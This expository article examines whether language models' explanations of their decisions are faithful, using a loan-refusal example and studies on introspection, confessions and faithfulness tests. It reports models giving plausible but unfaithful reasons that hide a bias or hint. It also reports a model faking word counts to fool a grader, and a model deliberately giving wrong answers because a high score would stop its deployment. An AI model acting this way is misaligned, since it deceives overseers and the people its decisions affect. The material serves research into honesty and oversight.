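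### Fitting a simple model around one application

When there are many facts to compare, it is more efficient to change them in random combinations and use a statistical model to separate their effects. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, does this. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) describes how LIME samples variants of one input, records which features each variant includes, and fits an interpretable model to the results. The fitted model is usually a weighted sum of the features, and variants closer to the original count for more in the fitting. The language model may be very complicated overall, but a simple formula may describe its behavior well enough near a single input.

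For the loan, let "job" be 1 if the file keeps the 14 months and 0 if it has five years, and let "postcode" be 1 for the original postcode and 0 for the new one. The three measured rates then fit the formula

refusal rate = 0.27 + 0.04 × job + 0.57 × postcode

The numbers 0.04 and 0.57 are the attributions, the share of the refusal rate that the formula assigns to each fact. With only three versions the formula just restates the table, but it becomes useful with twenty facts and several hundred versions. Those versions don't each need 100 runs, because the fit averages out much of the chance variation.

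SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017, divides the credit differently. It uses the Shapley value, which *llmSHAP* (2025) describes as a game-theory measure of how much each player contributes to a team's result. SHAP treats the facts in the file as the players, considers every order in which one could change them, and averages each fact's effect over those orders.

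Suppose again that the model refused the file with both changes only 7 times. Changing the postcode first lowers refusals by 57 points, and changing it after job length lowers them by 77, so its Shapley value is the average, 67. Job length's value is the average of 4 and 24, which is 14. The two values add up to 81, the whole fall from 88 to 7. Job length mattered almost only under the new postcode, but its value of 14 doesn't show this. Wachter and colleagues object more broadly that simple local models can give widely varying estimates of a variable's importance, even in easy cases.

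Both methods were designed for models that answer almost instantly and at almost no cost. A prompt of 15 sentences has 2¹⁵, or 32,768, combinations of sentences to keep or drop. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) caps LIME at 1,000 calls per prompt, and prompts of that length always reach the cap. AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, worked out the cost of SHAP for loan records with 21 features. The standard general-purpose version needs about 5 × 21², or 2,205, calls per applicant. A version that samples four random orders needs 4 × 22 × 5, or 440. (The 5 in both sums is the number of typical records that supply replacement values.)

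*RoPE-LIME* (2026) reduces the cost further by calling the expensive model once and using a small open model to estimate how changes to the input affect that answer. The resulting explanation may describe the small model better than the one that made the decision.

### Stated reasons against measured ones

Asking the model for its reasons takes only one call, but the answer may not match what the queries find. AlMarri and colleagues asked four small models whether each feature had a positive, negative or neutral effect on their predictions. On average, the answers agreed with SHAP for 25% to 57% of features, depending on the model and the prompt, while guessing would give 33%. However, the question was about each feature's effect in general, not its effect on a particular decision.

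Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* Entity resolution means deciding whether two records, such as two shops' listings for a camera, describe the same thing. The researchers tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1-8B on ten datasets. Along with each decision, each model had to score the importance of every feature and propose an edit that would reverse its answer. They then made the proposed edits and asked the model again.

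When the edits were to whole fields, such as a product's name or price, the edits the models proposed reversed the decision in 63% to 81% of cases, compared with 82% to 100% for edits from query-based methods. This comparison slightly favors the query-based methods because they search for an edit by checking whether the answer changes. The importance scores are independent evidence that the query-based methods did better. Removing the features these methods ranked highest reduced the models' accuracy sooner than removing the features the models themselves ranked highest. The models' rankings also changed with the wording of the request.

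To reduce token use, Teofili and colleagues built a hybrid called Ellmer. It collects the model's explanations of its own decision under three different prompts, keeps the features that come up most often, and runs a query-based method on those alone. The results were close in quality to those of the full methods, which had a small but significant advantage. The paper's summary gives the saving as up to a factor of ten, while its detailed results show ten to a hundred times fewer tokens.

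Ellmer uses self-explanations only to choose which features to test, which is much safer than believing them. But it can miss a factor that the model never mentions. When the features are whole fields, Ellmer starts with half of them, so it would start with two of the loan application's four facts. If the model gave most of the weight to job length and the late payment under all three prompts, Ellmer would test those two and never try another postcode.

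## Asking a language model why it decided as it did

The loan model gave "employment history too short" as its reason, but the reruns contradicted this. The credit manager could press the model for a fuller answer. Whether that answer would be better depends on how the model produces it and what information it has.

### What happens when someone asks "why?"

The software adds the manager's question to the transcript, which already contains the system prompt, the application and the answer "refuse", and runs the model on the whole text. The model generates its explanation the same way it generated the decision, with no record of its reasons to draw on.

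Attention lets the model use some of its earlier computation when it explains a decision, including the activations from just before it wrote "refuse". Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model reporting on its own answer can therefore draw on reasoning it never put into words. But it may instead write what a loan officer would typically say, without using those activations.

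There is some evidence that models use their earlier activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a Claude model's answer as if the model had written it. In its next turn, the model described the word as an accident. When Lindsey repeated the test but added activations representing "bread" to the model's processing of the text before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. The visible text was the same both times, so the difference must have come from the activations.

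Even in the same session, the model's explanation is missing the role of chance. The refusal depended partly on a random draw made by software outside the model. If the draw had gone the other way, the model would have gone on to explain an approval of the same application. A complete explanation of any borderline decision would therefore include the fact that it could have gone either way, but the model learned to explain from people's writing, and people rarely explain loan decisions like that.

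Whether a fresh session loses more depends on the text the manager sends. If the manager resends the exact transcript, the model recomputes almost the same activations. Some providers hide the full chain of thought, so the manager can't resend it. If the manager only writes "Yesterday you refused an applicant with 14 months in the job. Why?", the model has only that sentence and its weights. The weights affect every decision, so the model might be able to report how it tends to treat short employment. It knows nothing else about what happened yesterday, but it will probably give an equally fluent answer.

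### Reasoning, rationales, rankings and counterfactuals

Reasoning that a model writes before a decision can influence the decision, but a model can also write steps that lead to an answer it already has. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes tests in which researchers compared Claude's written steps with its internal activity. The two matched when the model had to find the square root of 0.64. For the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. When given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to produce steps that would lead to the hinted answer.

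A rationale written after the decision has a different weakness. The word "refuse" is already in the text, so whatever the model writes next has to fit it, and a good argument for refusing fits very well.

The manager could also ask the model to rank the factors. Suppose it divides 100 points, giving job length 60, late payment 25, income 10 and postcode 5. This ranking is easier to compare with the reruns than a sentence is, and here it would be badly wrong, since the postcode mattered far more than job length. Even an accurate ranking can't show that two facts were each enough for a refusal, and unless the question is precise, the numbers may describe how the model usually decides rather than how it decided this case.

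A counterfactual, such as "I would have approved the application with five years in the job", is the easiest kind of explanation to test, because anyone with access to the model can change the input and run it again. Without special training, models can be very bad at predicting these results. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave the open-weight model Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a hint attached, such as "Hint: A", and asked whether removing the hint would change its answer, and to what. Removing it changed the answer in about half of the cases, but the model predicted a change in only 8.6% of them. It got the whole prediction right 8.9% of the time, which rose to 83.4% after fine-tuning on examples of its own behaviour.

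### A correct method that the model did not use

Anthropic's researchers found a simple example of a plausible but unfaithful explanation when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. It correctly answered 95. Their tracing showed that the model had estimated the sum and, in parallel, worked out its last digit, then combined the results. When they asked how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5 and carry the 1.

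Checking the explanation would not reveal the fault, because carrying the 1 does give 95. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic without such guidance. The two skills developed separately, and nothing in training forced them to match. A model's explanation of a loan decision could easily have the same fault, since its training text does not describe how its own layers treat a postcode.

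This example is one small sum on an older model, so it does not show how often models' explanations are wrong. The tracing method also captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts.

### Evidence that models know something about themselves

A model with privileged access should predict its own behaviour better than another model can, even if the other model has studied many examples of that behaviour. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua et al., 2024) tested this by asking models about their responses to hypothetical prompts, such as whether the answer would be an even number or would favour a short-term option. The researchers checked each prediction by running the prompt separately. Before training, the models were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on facts about its own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's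 accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%.

The researchers also trained a second model on the same facts about the first model's behaviour. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it. When they changed a model's behaviour with further training, its predictions about itself moved towards the new behaviour. The method failed on harder tasks, such as predicting features of a story the model would write.

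A model could get these predictions about its behavior right without any information about why it behaves that way. Binder and colleagues note that a model might work out its answer internally and then report the property it was asked to predict, which they call self-simulation. A loan model with this ability could correctly predict that it will refuse an application and still give the wrong reason for the refusal.

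Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer to the manager's question, because they asked models how much weight they gave to each factor. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary people. "Macbeth", for example, always chose between two flats that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. Each person preferred the option with the higher score:

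score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here each a is an attribute's value on a common scale, and each w is the weight that person gives the attribute. The researchers drew the weights at random between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, and common sense was no help in guessing his preferences. The training data contained 50 choices for each person but none of the weights.

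The researchers estimated the weights the models had learned from 50 new choices per person. In separate sessions, they asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the estimated ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. The original models, without the training on choices, managed only 0.10 and −0.01. Squaring 0.54 gives 0.29, so GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in its weights. Training on examples of accurate reports raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.75 for people whose weights were not among the examples. (The human participants in the study by Morris and colleagues did slightly better when choosing homes, though with preferences of their own.)

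Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are sceptical about most such findings but call this the most carefully controlled positive result. They add that the same training improved reports of preferences nobody had trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70. Like Plunkett and colleagues, they caution that fine-tuning on choices may also have stored a description of those preferences, which the models could then retrieve without monitoring a decision as they make it. The reports also concern stable habits, whereas the loan applicant wants to know the reason for one refusal.

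In the experiment with hints, Li and colleagues also trained a different model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how Qwen would respond. It was right 58.1% of the time, compared with 83.4% for Qwen trained on itself. Models had a similar advantage when describing their own activations. Self-simulation could explain the result with hints, since a copy of Qwen can predict Qwen's answer by working out what it would answer itself. Singh and colleagues argue that the advantage with activations follows from the architecture, because a model already computes with activations in that form, while another model has to learn to translate them. The arrangement is practical for a bank because the explainer is a fine-tuned copy, so the model that makes the decisions can stay frozen.

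None of this shows that a model can detect something in its activations as it runs. Lindsey tested this by injecting concepts, a form of steering. In one case, Lindsey added a direction representing "all caps" to Claude Opus 4.1's activations while asking whether the model noticed an injected "thought". The model reported one and linked it to loudness or shouting. It did so before the injection had affected any of its text, so it can't have inferred the concept from its own words.

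At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and identified the injected concept about 20% of the time. The standard Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that other details in the models' reports may be invented. Both models are well over a year old, so the 20% figure is weak evidence about current ones. *Training Introspective Behavior* (Fonseca Rivera, 2025) reports that fine-tuning raised a much smaller model's accuracy at this task from 0.4% to 85%.

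### Simpler explanations for the same results

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out a weakness in the comparison between models. Two models may differ in their training data or in how they learn, so one may predict itself better than it predicts the other without any introspection. Singh and colleagues describe a stricter test that Song and colleagues proposed in 2025. In this test, a model's reports must be more reliable than any process available to an outsider using the same amount of computation or less.

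Singh and colleagues applied similar reasoning to experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations. In one, by Ji-An and colleagues, a model read short accounts of good and bad behaviour. Each account had one of two labels, depending on which side of a dividing line the model's activations fell on. After seeing enough examples, the model could label new accounts, which seemed to show that it had access to its own activations. But simple classifiers did as well or better using only the numbers that represent each token before the first layer. When the researchers redrew the line so that it no longer followed the meaning of the text, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always guessing the most common label.

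A study in which models had to predict how strongly competing answers, such as Paris and Rome, showed up in their own processing found much the same. Classifiers that saw only two of the names involved scored 48% to 57%, and the models scored 42% to 54%. This comparison is less even, because the classifiers learned from 450 examples and the models from 30. In both studies the input contained enough information for the task, so success did not prove that the models had privileged access to their own processing, though they may still have it.

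Concept injection is harder to dismiss in this way, because the researcher changes the model's activations and leaves no clue in the input. Singh and colleagues asked what the models were detecting. They added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt insists that the model is obsessed with, say, gardening, but the activations are unchanged. Gemma-3-27B, which could answer only "injection" or "no injection", reported an injection in 48.5% of these trials. It reported one in 10.9% of the trials with a real injection, and in none of the trials with neither an injection nor a gaslighting prompt.

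Those figures exaggerate the confusion, since a model that detected the strange prompt had no answer option for it. But the models also failed when they could choose "prompt manipulation" as a third answer. With one wording of the question, Llama-3.1-70B called real injections "injection" 40.2% of the time and "prompt manipulation" 37.6%. The models' reports could therefore reflect a general sensitivity to anything unusual. Consistent with this, *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that large open models could often detect that something was wrong but could not reliably identify the concept. Neither team tested Lindsey's Claude models, whose activations are not accessible outside Anthropic. Singh and colleagues say that training could probably teach models to distinguish injections from prompt manipulation.

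### Using a report without settling the dispute

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as introspection. Singh and colleagues imagine a mechanism that produces the sentence "my activations were altered" whenever an internal quantity exceeds a threshold. The mechanism's reports could be reliable, but Singh and colleagues would not call this introspection, because nothing in the mechanism represents the model's state *as* a state of the model.

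The credit manager doesn't need that distinction. The loan model's reports would be useful if they named the postcode whenever it had decided the matter, however the model produced them. If they named job length regardless, they wouldn't be useful, even if the model could genuinely introspect about something else. It is sensible to treat each report as a lead and check it by rerunning the model. Li and colleagues, who are optimistic about training models to explain themselves, also say that high-stakes uses always need more rigorous checks.

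The dispute matters more when the manager can't rerun the decision, for example because the provider has withdrawn that version of the model. The manager would then have to trust the model's report. The best results so far came from models that researchers had trained to report on themselves, and those results concern general tendencies or simple predictions. They don't justify relying on an ordinary model's account of a single refusal.

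### Confessions: reports rewarded only for honesty

Developers often train models by scoring their answers and making high-scoring ones more likely. If admitting a mistake lowers the score, training discourages admissions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to avoid this. Researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a second output, called a confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for reporting it.

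In one test, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It put "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences even where the count was wrong, which could fool a grader that counts badly. In its confession, it reported not meeting the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This is a share of all cases, so it doesn't show how often the model failed to confess when it misbehaved. If the model misbehaved in 20% of cases, for instance, it failed to confess to more than a fifth of its misbehaviour.

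The scoring model can make mistakes too, so a dishonest confession might sometimes earn a reward. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is still usually the easier way to score well. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader. It then earns more on average by cheating than by trying to solve the task. When it confesses, it earns more by telling the truth as long as a truthful account has a better than 50% chance of convincing the grader, and a model that cheated can easily show how it did so. An experiment with a deliberately weak grader supports this argument. During training, the model got better at fooling the grader with its answers, while the share of failures it confessed rose to nearly 100%.

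In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to name the instruction it had broken and less likely to just express doubt. Confessions seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model gave wrong answers on purpose because a high score would have stopped its deployment. The model often confessed to the wrong answers but left out the reason.

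That omission matters to anyone who wants to know why a model made a decision. Confessions mainly cover whether an answer followed instructions, and a confession can be correct about that without explaining what caused the answer. Barak and colleagues also tested how well a monitor, a system that checks a model's behaviour, could use confessions to detect whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer. In many cases, the monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought.

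If the bank's system prompt told the model not to consider postcodes, the model would have to state in its confession whether it had complied. Without that instruction, it might not mention the postcode. Even with the instruction, the confession could be wrong, because the model might not recognise that a postcode had affected its decision. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from unrecognised mistakes or ambiguous instructions. The bank can copy the format of a confession into its own prompt, but it would not get the benefit of the training.

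### Choosing how to ask

To learn about one refusal, the manager should ask in the same session or resend the exact transcript, so that the decision and the activations behind it are available to the model. But the transcript also contains the word "refuse", and the model may simply write a case for refusing. Plunkett and colleagues avoided this by asking models to imagine making a choice and to report only how much weight they gave each factor. The manager can do the same with the application in a fresh session and compare the answers. If the model attributes the refusal to job length in the first session but gives the postcode the most weight in the fresh one, at least one of the answers is wrong. Matching answers are weaker evidence, since both could come from common beliefs about lending.

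Asking the model for reasons before it decides is a different procedure and might change how often it refuses the application. The bank may prefer this procedure for future applicants, but it would need a new baseline. For a decision the model has already made, the manager can only ask afterwards.

An open question about a loan decision shows which factors the model mentions unprompted. Asking it to score a fixed list, such as income, job length, late payments and postcode, gives numbers that are easier to compare with reruns in which those factors are changed. But the list can distort the answer. The model might give the postcode some weight only because it is listed, or none because lenders are not supposed to use it. Asking the open question in a separate session helps, as does adding something irrelevant to the list, such as the application's reference number. If the model gives the reference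 number 15 points out of 100, a score of 15 for another factor is weak evidence that the factor mattered.

Plunkett and colleagues averaged the answers to ten prompts, each in its own session, and dropped invalid answers, such as those that left out an attribute. Averaging reduces chance variation but not an error that all the answers share. Suppose the loan model's reports overstate job length by 30 points on average, with a standard deviation of 12. The average of ten reports has a standard deviation of 12 ÷ √10, or about 3.8, but is still about 30 points too high. Varying the wording helps if part of the error comes from the wording. That may well be the case, since Teofili and colleagues found that asking differently changed models' rankings.

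If the manager can ask only one question, they should ask what change to the application would have led to approval. The answer may be no more faithful than any other explanation, but the manager can test it by making that change and running the application again.

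## Testing whether a model's explanation is faithful

The credit manager can check a single explanation by making the change it suggests and running the application again. That takes many runs for every refusal, so it helps to know in advance how often this model's explanations are right. Since 2023, researchers have developed several tests to score a model's explanations across many decisions. The tests measure different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

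### Planting a hint

One way to test whether a model's explanation is faithful is to add a cue to the prompt that influences the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023, for example by attributing an answer to an authority figure or arranging the answers to worked examples in a pattern. The cues shifted the models' answers, but the models never mentioned them in their chains of thought.

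The usual procedure is to ask each question with and without a hint and keep only the cases in which the hint changed the answer. The score is the share of those cases in which the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. The manager could add the sentence "A senior colleague thinks we should refuse this one" to applications that the loan model normally approves. If the model then refuses an applicant and gives their income as the reason, its explanation omits the sentence that changed the decision.

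Young reports that when Chen and colleagues tested six types of hint in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that influenced it and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Young then gave the same types of hint to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each type. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, about 29% of those given with a hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of their influenced answers. A model's family and training method predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did.

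The score also depends on whether one checks the chain of thought or the final answer. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young concludes that the models recognise the hints but suppress them. A simpler explanation may be that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an applicant who sees only the final answer would miss the hint. Deciding what counts as an acknowledgement is also difficult. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

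*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. For example, a colleague's opinion might lead the loan model to focus more on the late payment, which then decides the outcome. An explanation that cited only the late payment would be accurate but incomplete. The bank would still want to know about the colleague's opinion, because without it the applicant would have got the loan.

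A more practical problem is that the test works only on models that follow hints. Suppose the colleague's sentence changes 40 of an older model's 200 approvals, and the model acknowledges it in 10 of them. The score is 25%, with a margin of about 13 points either side. If the sentence changes only two of a newer model's approvals and the model acknowledges it in one, the score is 50%, but two cases are too few to tell a good explainer from a bad one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem, and quotes Anthropic's statement in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 model card that it had no viable dedicated test of whether reasoning was faithful. The problem does not affect every model, since Young's open-weight models still followed plenty of hints. But a model that ignores planted opinions may still be influenced by a postcode and fail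 to say so, and a hint test would not reveal that.

### Comparing influence with mention

Ordinary changes to the input avoid this problem because they don't depend on misleading the model. In 2023, Atanasova and colleagues proposed inserting a random word into a question and asking the model again. If the word changes the answer but the explanation doesn't mention the word, they count the explanation as unfaithful.

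*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Qwen2.5-72B read that an older man was sweeping the ground while someone else entered a building, and had to decide whether it followed that the man was outdoors. It gave 99.8% probability to the answer that the text left this open. When the researchers changed "building" to "greyish building", it gave 93.8% to the answer that the man was outdoors, and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. A reader would be unlikely to guess that "greyish" mattered, so the test has to rerun the model on the changed text instead of relying on a reader's judgement.

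A model can get a perfect score on this test by repeating the whole input in every explanation, since it then mentions every word that mattered. Siegel and colleagues therefore also count mentions of words that made no difference. Their phi-Correlational Counterfactual Test (Phi-CCT) measures the correlation between whether a change to the input altered the decision and whether the explanation mentioned that change. A score of 1 means the model mentions a change exactly when it alters the decision, and 0 means the mentions don't help predict which changes mattered.

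Suppose the manager takes 200 applications and runs each in two versions that differ only in the postcode. To reduce the effect of chance, the manager runs each version several times and counts the decision as changed if the majority answer differs. The manager then checks whether the explanation for the second version mentions the postcode.

| | Postcode mentioned | Postcode not mentioned | Total |
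|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode changed the decision | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Postcode did not change the decision | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| Total | 25 | 175 | 200 |

For a table of this kind, the correlation is

Phi-CCT = (10 × 135 − 40 × 15) ÷ √(50 × 150 × 25 × 175) = 750 ÷ 5,728 = 0.13

The model mentioned the postcode in 20% of the cases where it mattered and 10% of those where it didn't. With 200 pairs, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 6% of the time, so the manager can't be sure that the mentions carry any information. The 40 cases in the top row are more concerning, because in each one the postcode decided whether somebody got a loan and the explanation gave other reasons.

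The correlation is also flawed, as Siegel and colleagues show in detail, because it depends on how often the changes alter the decision as well as on how well the model explains them. A model that mentions 90% of the influential factors and 10% of the others scores 0.80 if half of the changes alter the decision. If one change alters the decision for every hundred that don't, the same model scores only 0.26, because its unnecessary mentions far outnumber its correct ones. Real rates can be nearly this low. On one of the datasets, only 1.4% of the inserted words changed the answer of Qwen2.5-72B. When so few changes matter, the correlation also favours short explanations, because they mention fewer factors of either kind.

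To avoid this problem, Siegel and colleagues asked for explanations of different lengths, from very concise to very comprehensive. They plotted the rate of correct mentions against the rate of unnecessary ones for each length, then measured the area under the resulting curve, a score they call F-AUROC. It runs from 0.5, for mentions that carry no information, to 1, and does not depend on how often the changes matter. If the manager tries only one length, the loan model's rates of 20% and 10% give a score of 0.55.

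Siegel and colleagues used these tests on 75 models, mostly open-weight models with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. Models that were better at the tasks also gave more faithful explanations on every measure, and so did larger models within each family. But the tasks tested common sense, where the reason that sounds right is usually also the one that leads to the right answer. If a model had used an applicant's postcode, the real reason would sound worse, and they warn that their tests could overestimate faithfulness in such cases.

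### Predicting the model's next decision

Checking for a word also misses much of what an explanation conveys. "Employment history too short" tells a reader to expect a different answer for someone with a longer history, and "the postcode is in a high-risk area" makes a prediction about applicants who live elsewhere. Mayne and colleagues test explanations by these predictions. An observer sees a question, the model's answer, and a related question, and predicts how the model will answer the related one. The observer makes the prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The property they measure is simulatability, and their score is the Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

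NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is 0.30. A score of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they misled the observer.

The loan application from the earlier reruns shows how an explanation can score below zero. The observer knows that the model refused the original application and has to predict its answers to two edited versions. The model refuses the version with five years in the job 84% of the time and the version with another postcode 31% of the time. Suppose that, without an explanation, the observer predicts a refusal for both, which gives an average accuracy of 57.5%. An observer who reads "employment history too short" would instead predict an approval for the applicant with five years in the job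 and a refusal for the one with another postcode. That lowers the accuracy to 23.5% and gives an NSG of −0.80. If the explanation had cited the postcode, the observer would have been right 76.5% of the time, for an NSG of 0.45. Even this score is well short of 1, because the model's answers vary randomly between runs and the observer can't predict each one.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and used five language models as observers, some of them also among the 18. Their 7,000 pairs of real records came from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, income and staff turnover, and the records in each pair differed in at most two features. They used real records because a random edit may produce a patient who makes no medical sense. They limited the differences because a record that differs too much tests the observer's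 knowledge instead of the explanation. In an example they borrow, a model's answer is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea. To predict the model's answer about a pea and a dollar bill, the observer needs the model's estimate of the bill's weight, which isn't in the explanation.

All 18 models gave explanations that helped observers on average, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. In the best cases, explanations corrected about a third of the observers' mistakes. NSG ranged by subject from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes. Larger Qwen 3 models did better than smaller ones, but size made no clear difference among the proprietary models, which qualifies the trend that Siegel and colleagues reported.

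Some explanations made the observers' predictions worse. In roughly 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five observers predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen 3 model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar explanation for the same dilemma and also acted inconsistently with it.

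That explanation seems to have concealed a bias, but the case was not typical. In the income data, observers were more likely to make mistakes when the two records differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues think that most of the unfaithful explanations arose because complicated criteria are hard to put into words.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one that a model from another family had written for the same answer. The models' own explanations had a higher NSG in every family, by 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 and up to 4.3 for GPT-5. They take this as evidence that models have privileged access to how they decide, but the advantage is small. Explanations by GPT-5 models had an NSG of 35.9%, and the substitutes scored 31.7%, so a model that knew only the question and the answer could provide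 nearly nine tenths of the benefit. The explanations therefore seem to have helped observers mostly by giving a sensible account of how such questions are usually decided. That account may often be true of the model, but it would fail when a model decides in an unusual way.

The study has other limits. Because the NSG is an average, it gives little information about the worst explanations. The main results come from yes-or-no questions about tabular records, so they apply better to loan applications than to, say, a model's advice on a contract. None of the models had an obvious incentive to mislead, and Mayne and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold for one that did. They also saw occasional signs that a model could tell it was being tested.

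### Whether the explanation contains enough

An explanation can improve predictions and still leave out most of what mattered. *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* (Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath, 2026) sets a higher standard. It calls an explanation sufficient if it contains enough information to account for the model's output, meaning that the model should respond the same way to any input that the explanation fits.

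Testing this requires a supply of such inputs, and Nguyen and colleagues have the model write them. The procedure for the loan model would be:

1. Run the model on an application and record how often it refuses.
2. Ask the model to explain the refusal.
3. Give the model only the explanation, and have it write other applications that the explanation would fit.
4. Run the model on these applications and compare its answers with those in step 1.

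If "employment history too short" were sufficient, the model would refuse the new applications about as often as it refuses the original. If it approves many of them, something else must have contributed to the first refusal. Unlike tests of a chosen factor, this test works even if nobody suspects the postcode beforehand.

The result depends on which inputs the test includes. Nguyen and colleagues prove that an explanation can be sufficient for one collection of inputs and insufficient for another, unless every input that fits the explanation gets the same output. Suppose all the new loan applications came from the original applicant's postcode. The model would refuse nearly all of them, and job length would appear to explain the refusals. With applications from the whole country, the explanation would fail. Having the model write the applications is meant to give the explanation a fair chance,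 since they reflect how the model interprets its wording. But if the model never varies the postcode, the test won't show that the postcode affects the decision.

Even in this favourable setting, Nguyen and colleagues found that explanations were generally insufficient, and that larger or more accurate models did hardly any better. This is compatible with the positive case that Mayne and colleagues make, because an NSG of 37% still leaves observers with nearly two thirds of their mistakes. (Chance accounts for some of these. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who knew the model's most likely answer to every question would reach an NSG of 77.8%, compared with the 35.6% that its explanations achieved.) They disagree about how much a reader should expect from an explanation. One that rules out some wrong expectations is useful, but readers should not treat it as a full account of the decision.

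*Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) tests explanations from eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models. It takes the three factors that a model cites as most important, and measures whether changing each one alters the output (necessity) and whether keeping it preserves the output (sufficiency). When the models explained a recommendation, more than half of the responses left out a factor that scored higher on necessity than the weakest of the three cited. When they explained why they had flagged a prompt, about a quarter of the responses did. The lists were informative, but a manager who looked only at the cited factors would often have missed a stronger one. Teofili and colleagues' hybrid method has the same weakness, because it takes its shortlist of features from the model's own explanations.

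### Do these tests suit language models at all?

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit self-explanations. Many of these tests change the input and compare the outputs, an approach that dates from simpler models. It relies on assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in 2020, for example that if a model makes similar decisions in similar cases, its reasoning in those cases must also be similar. The paper gives three reasons why these assumptions fail for language models.

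The most obvious reason for a low score is that a language model can give different answers to the same input. The loan manager's repeated runs allow for this, and Mayne and colleagues measured its effect by having two of their models answer every question many times. With this variation, the highest NSG possible was 77.8% for one model and 91.0% for the other. Both scored about 35%, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

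Language models also react to trivial details, so if the manager drops a comma while changing the postcode, the missing comma may be what alters the decision. The manager can check for this with an irrelevant edit, such as the new reference number. Asking for an explanation can also affect the answer, which the manager can avoid by testing the prompt that the bank uses for real applicants. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they reworded their prompts, which is somewhat reassuring.

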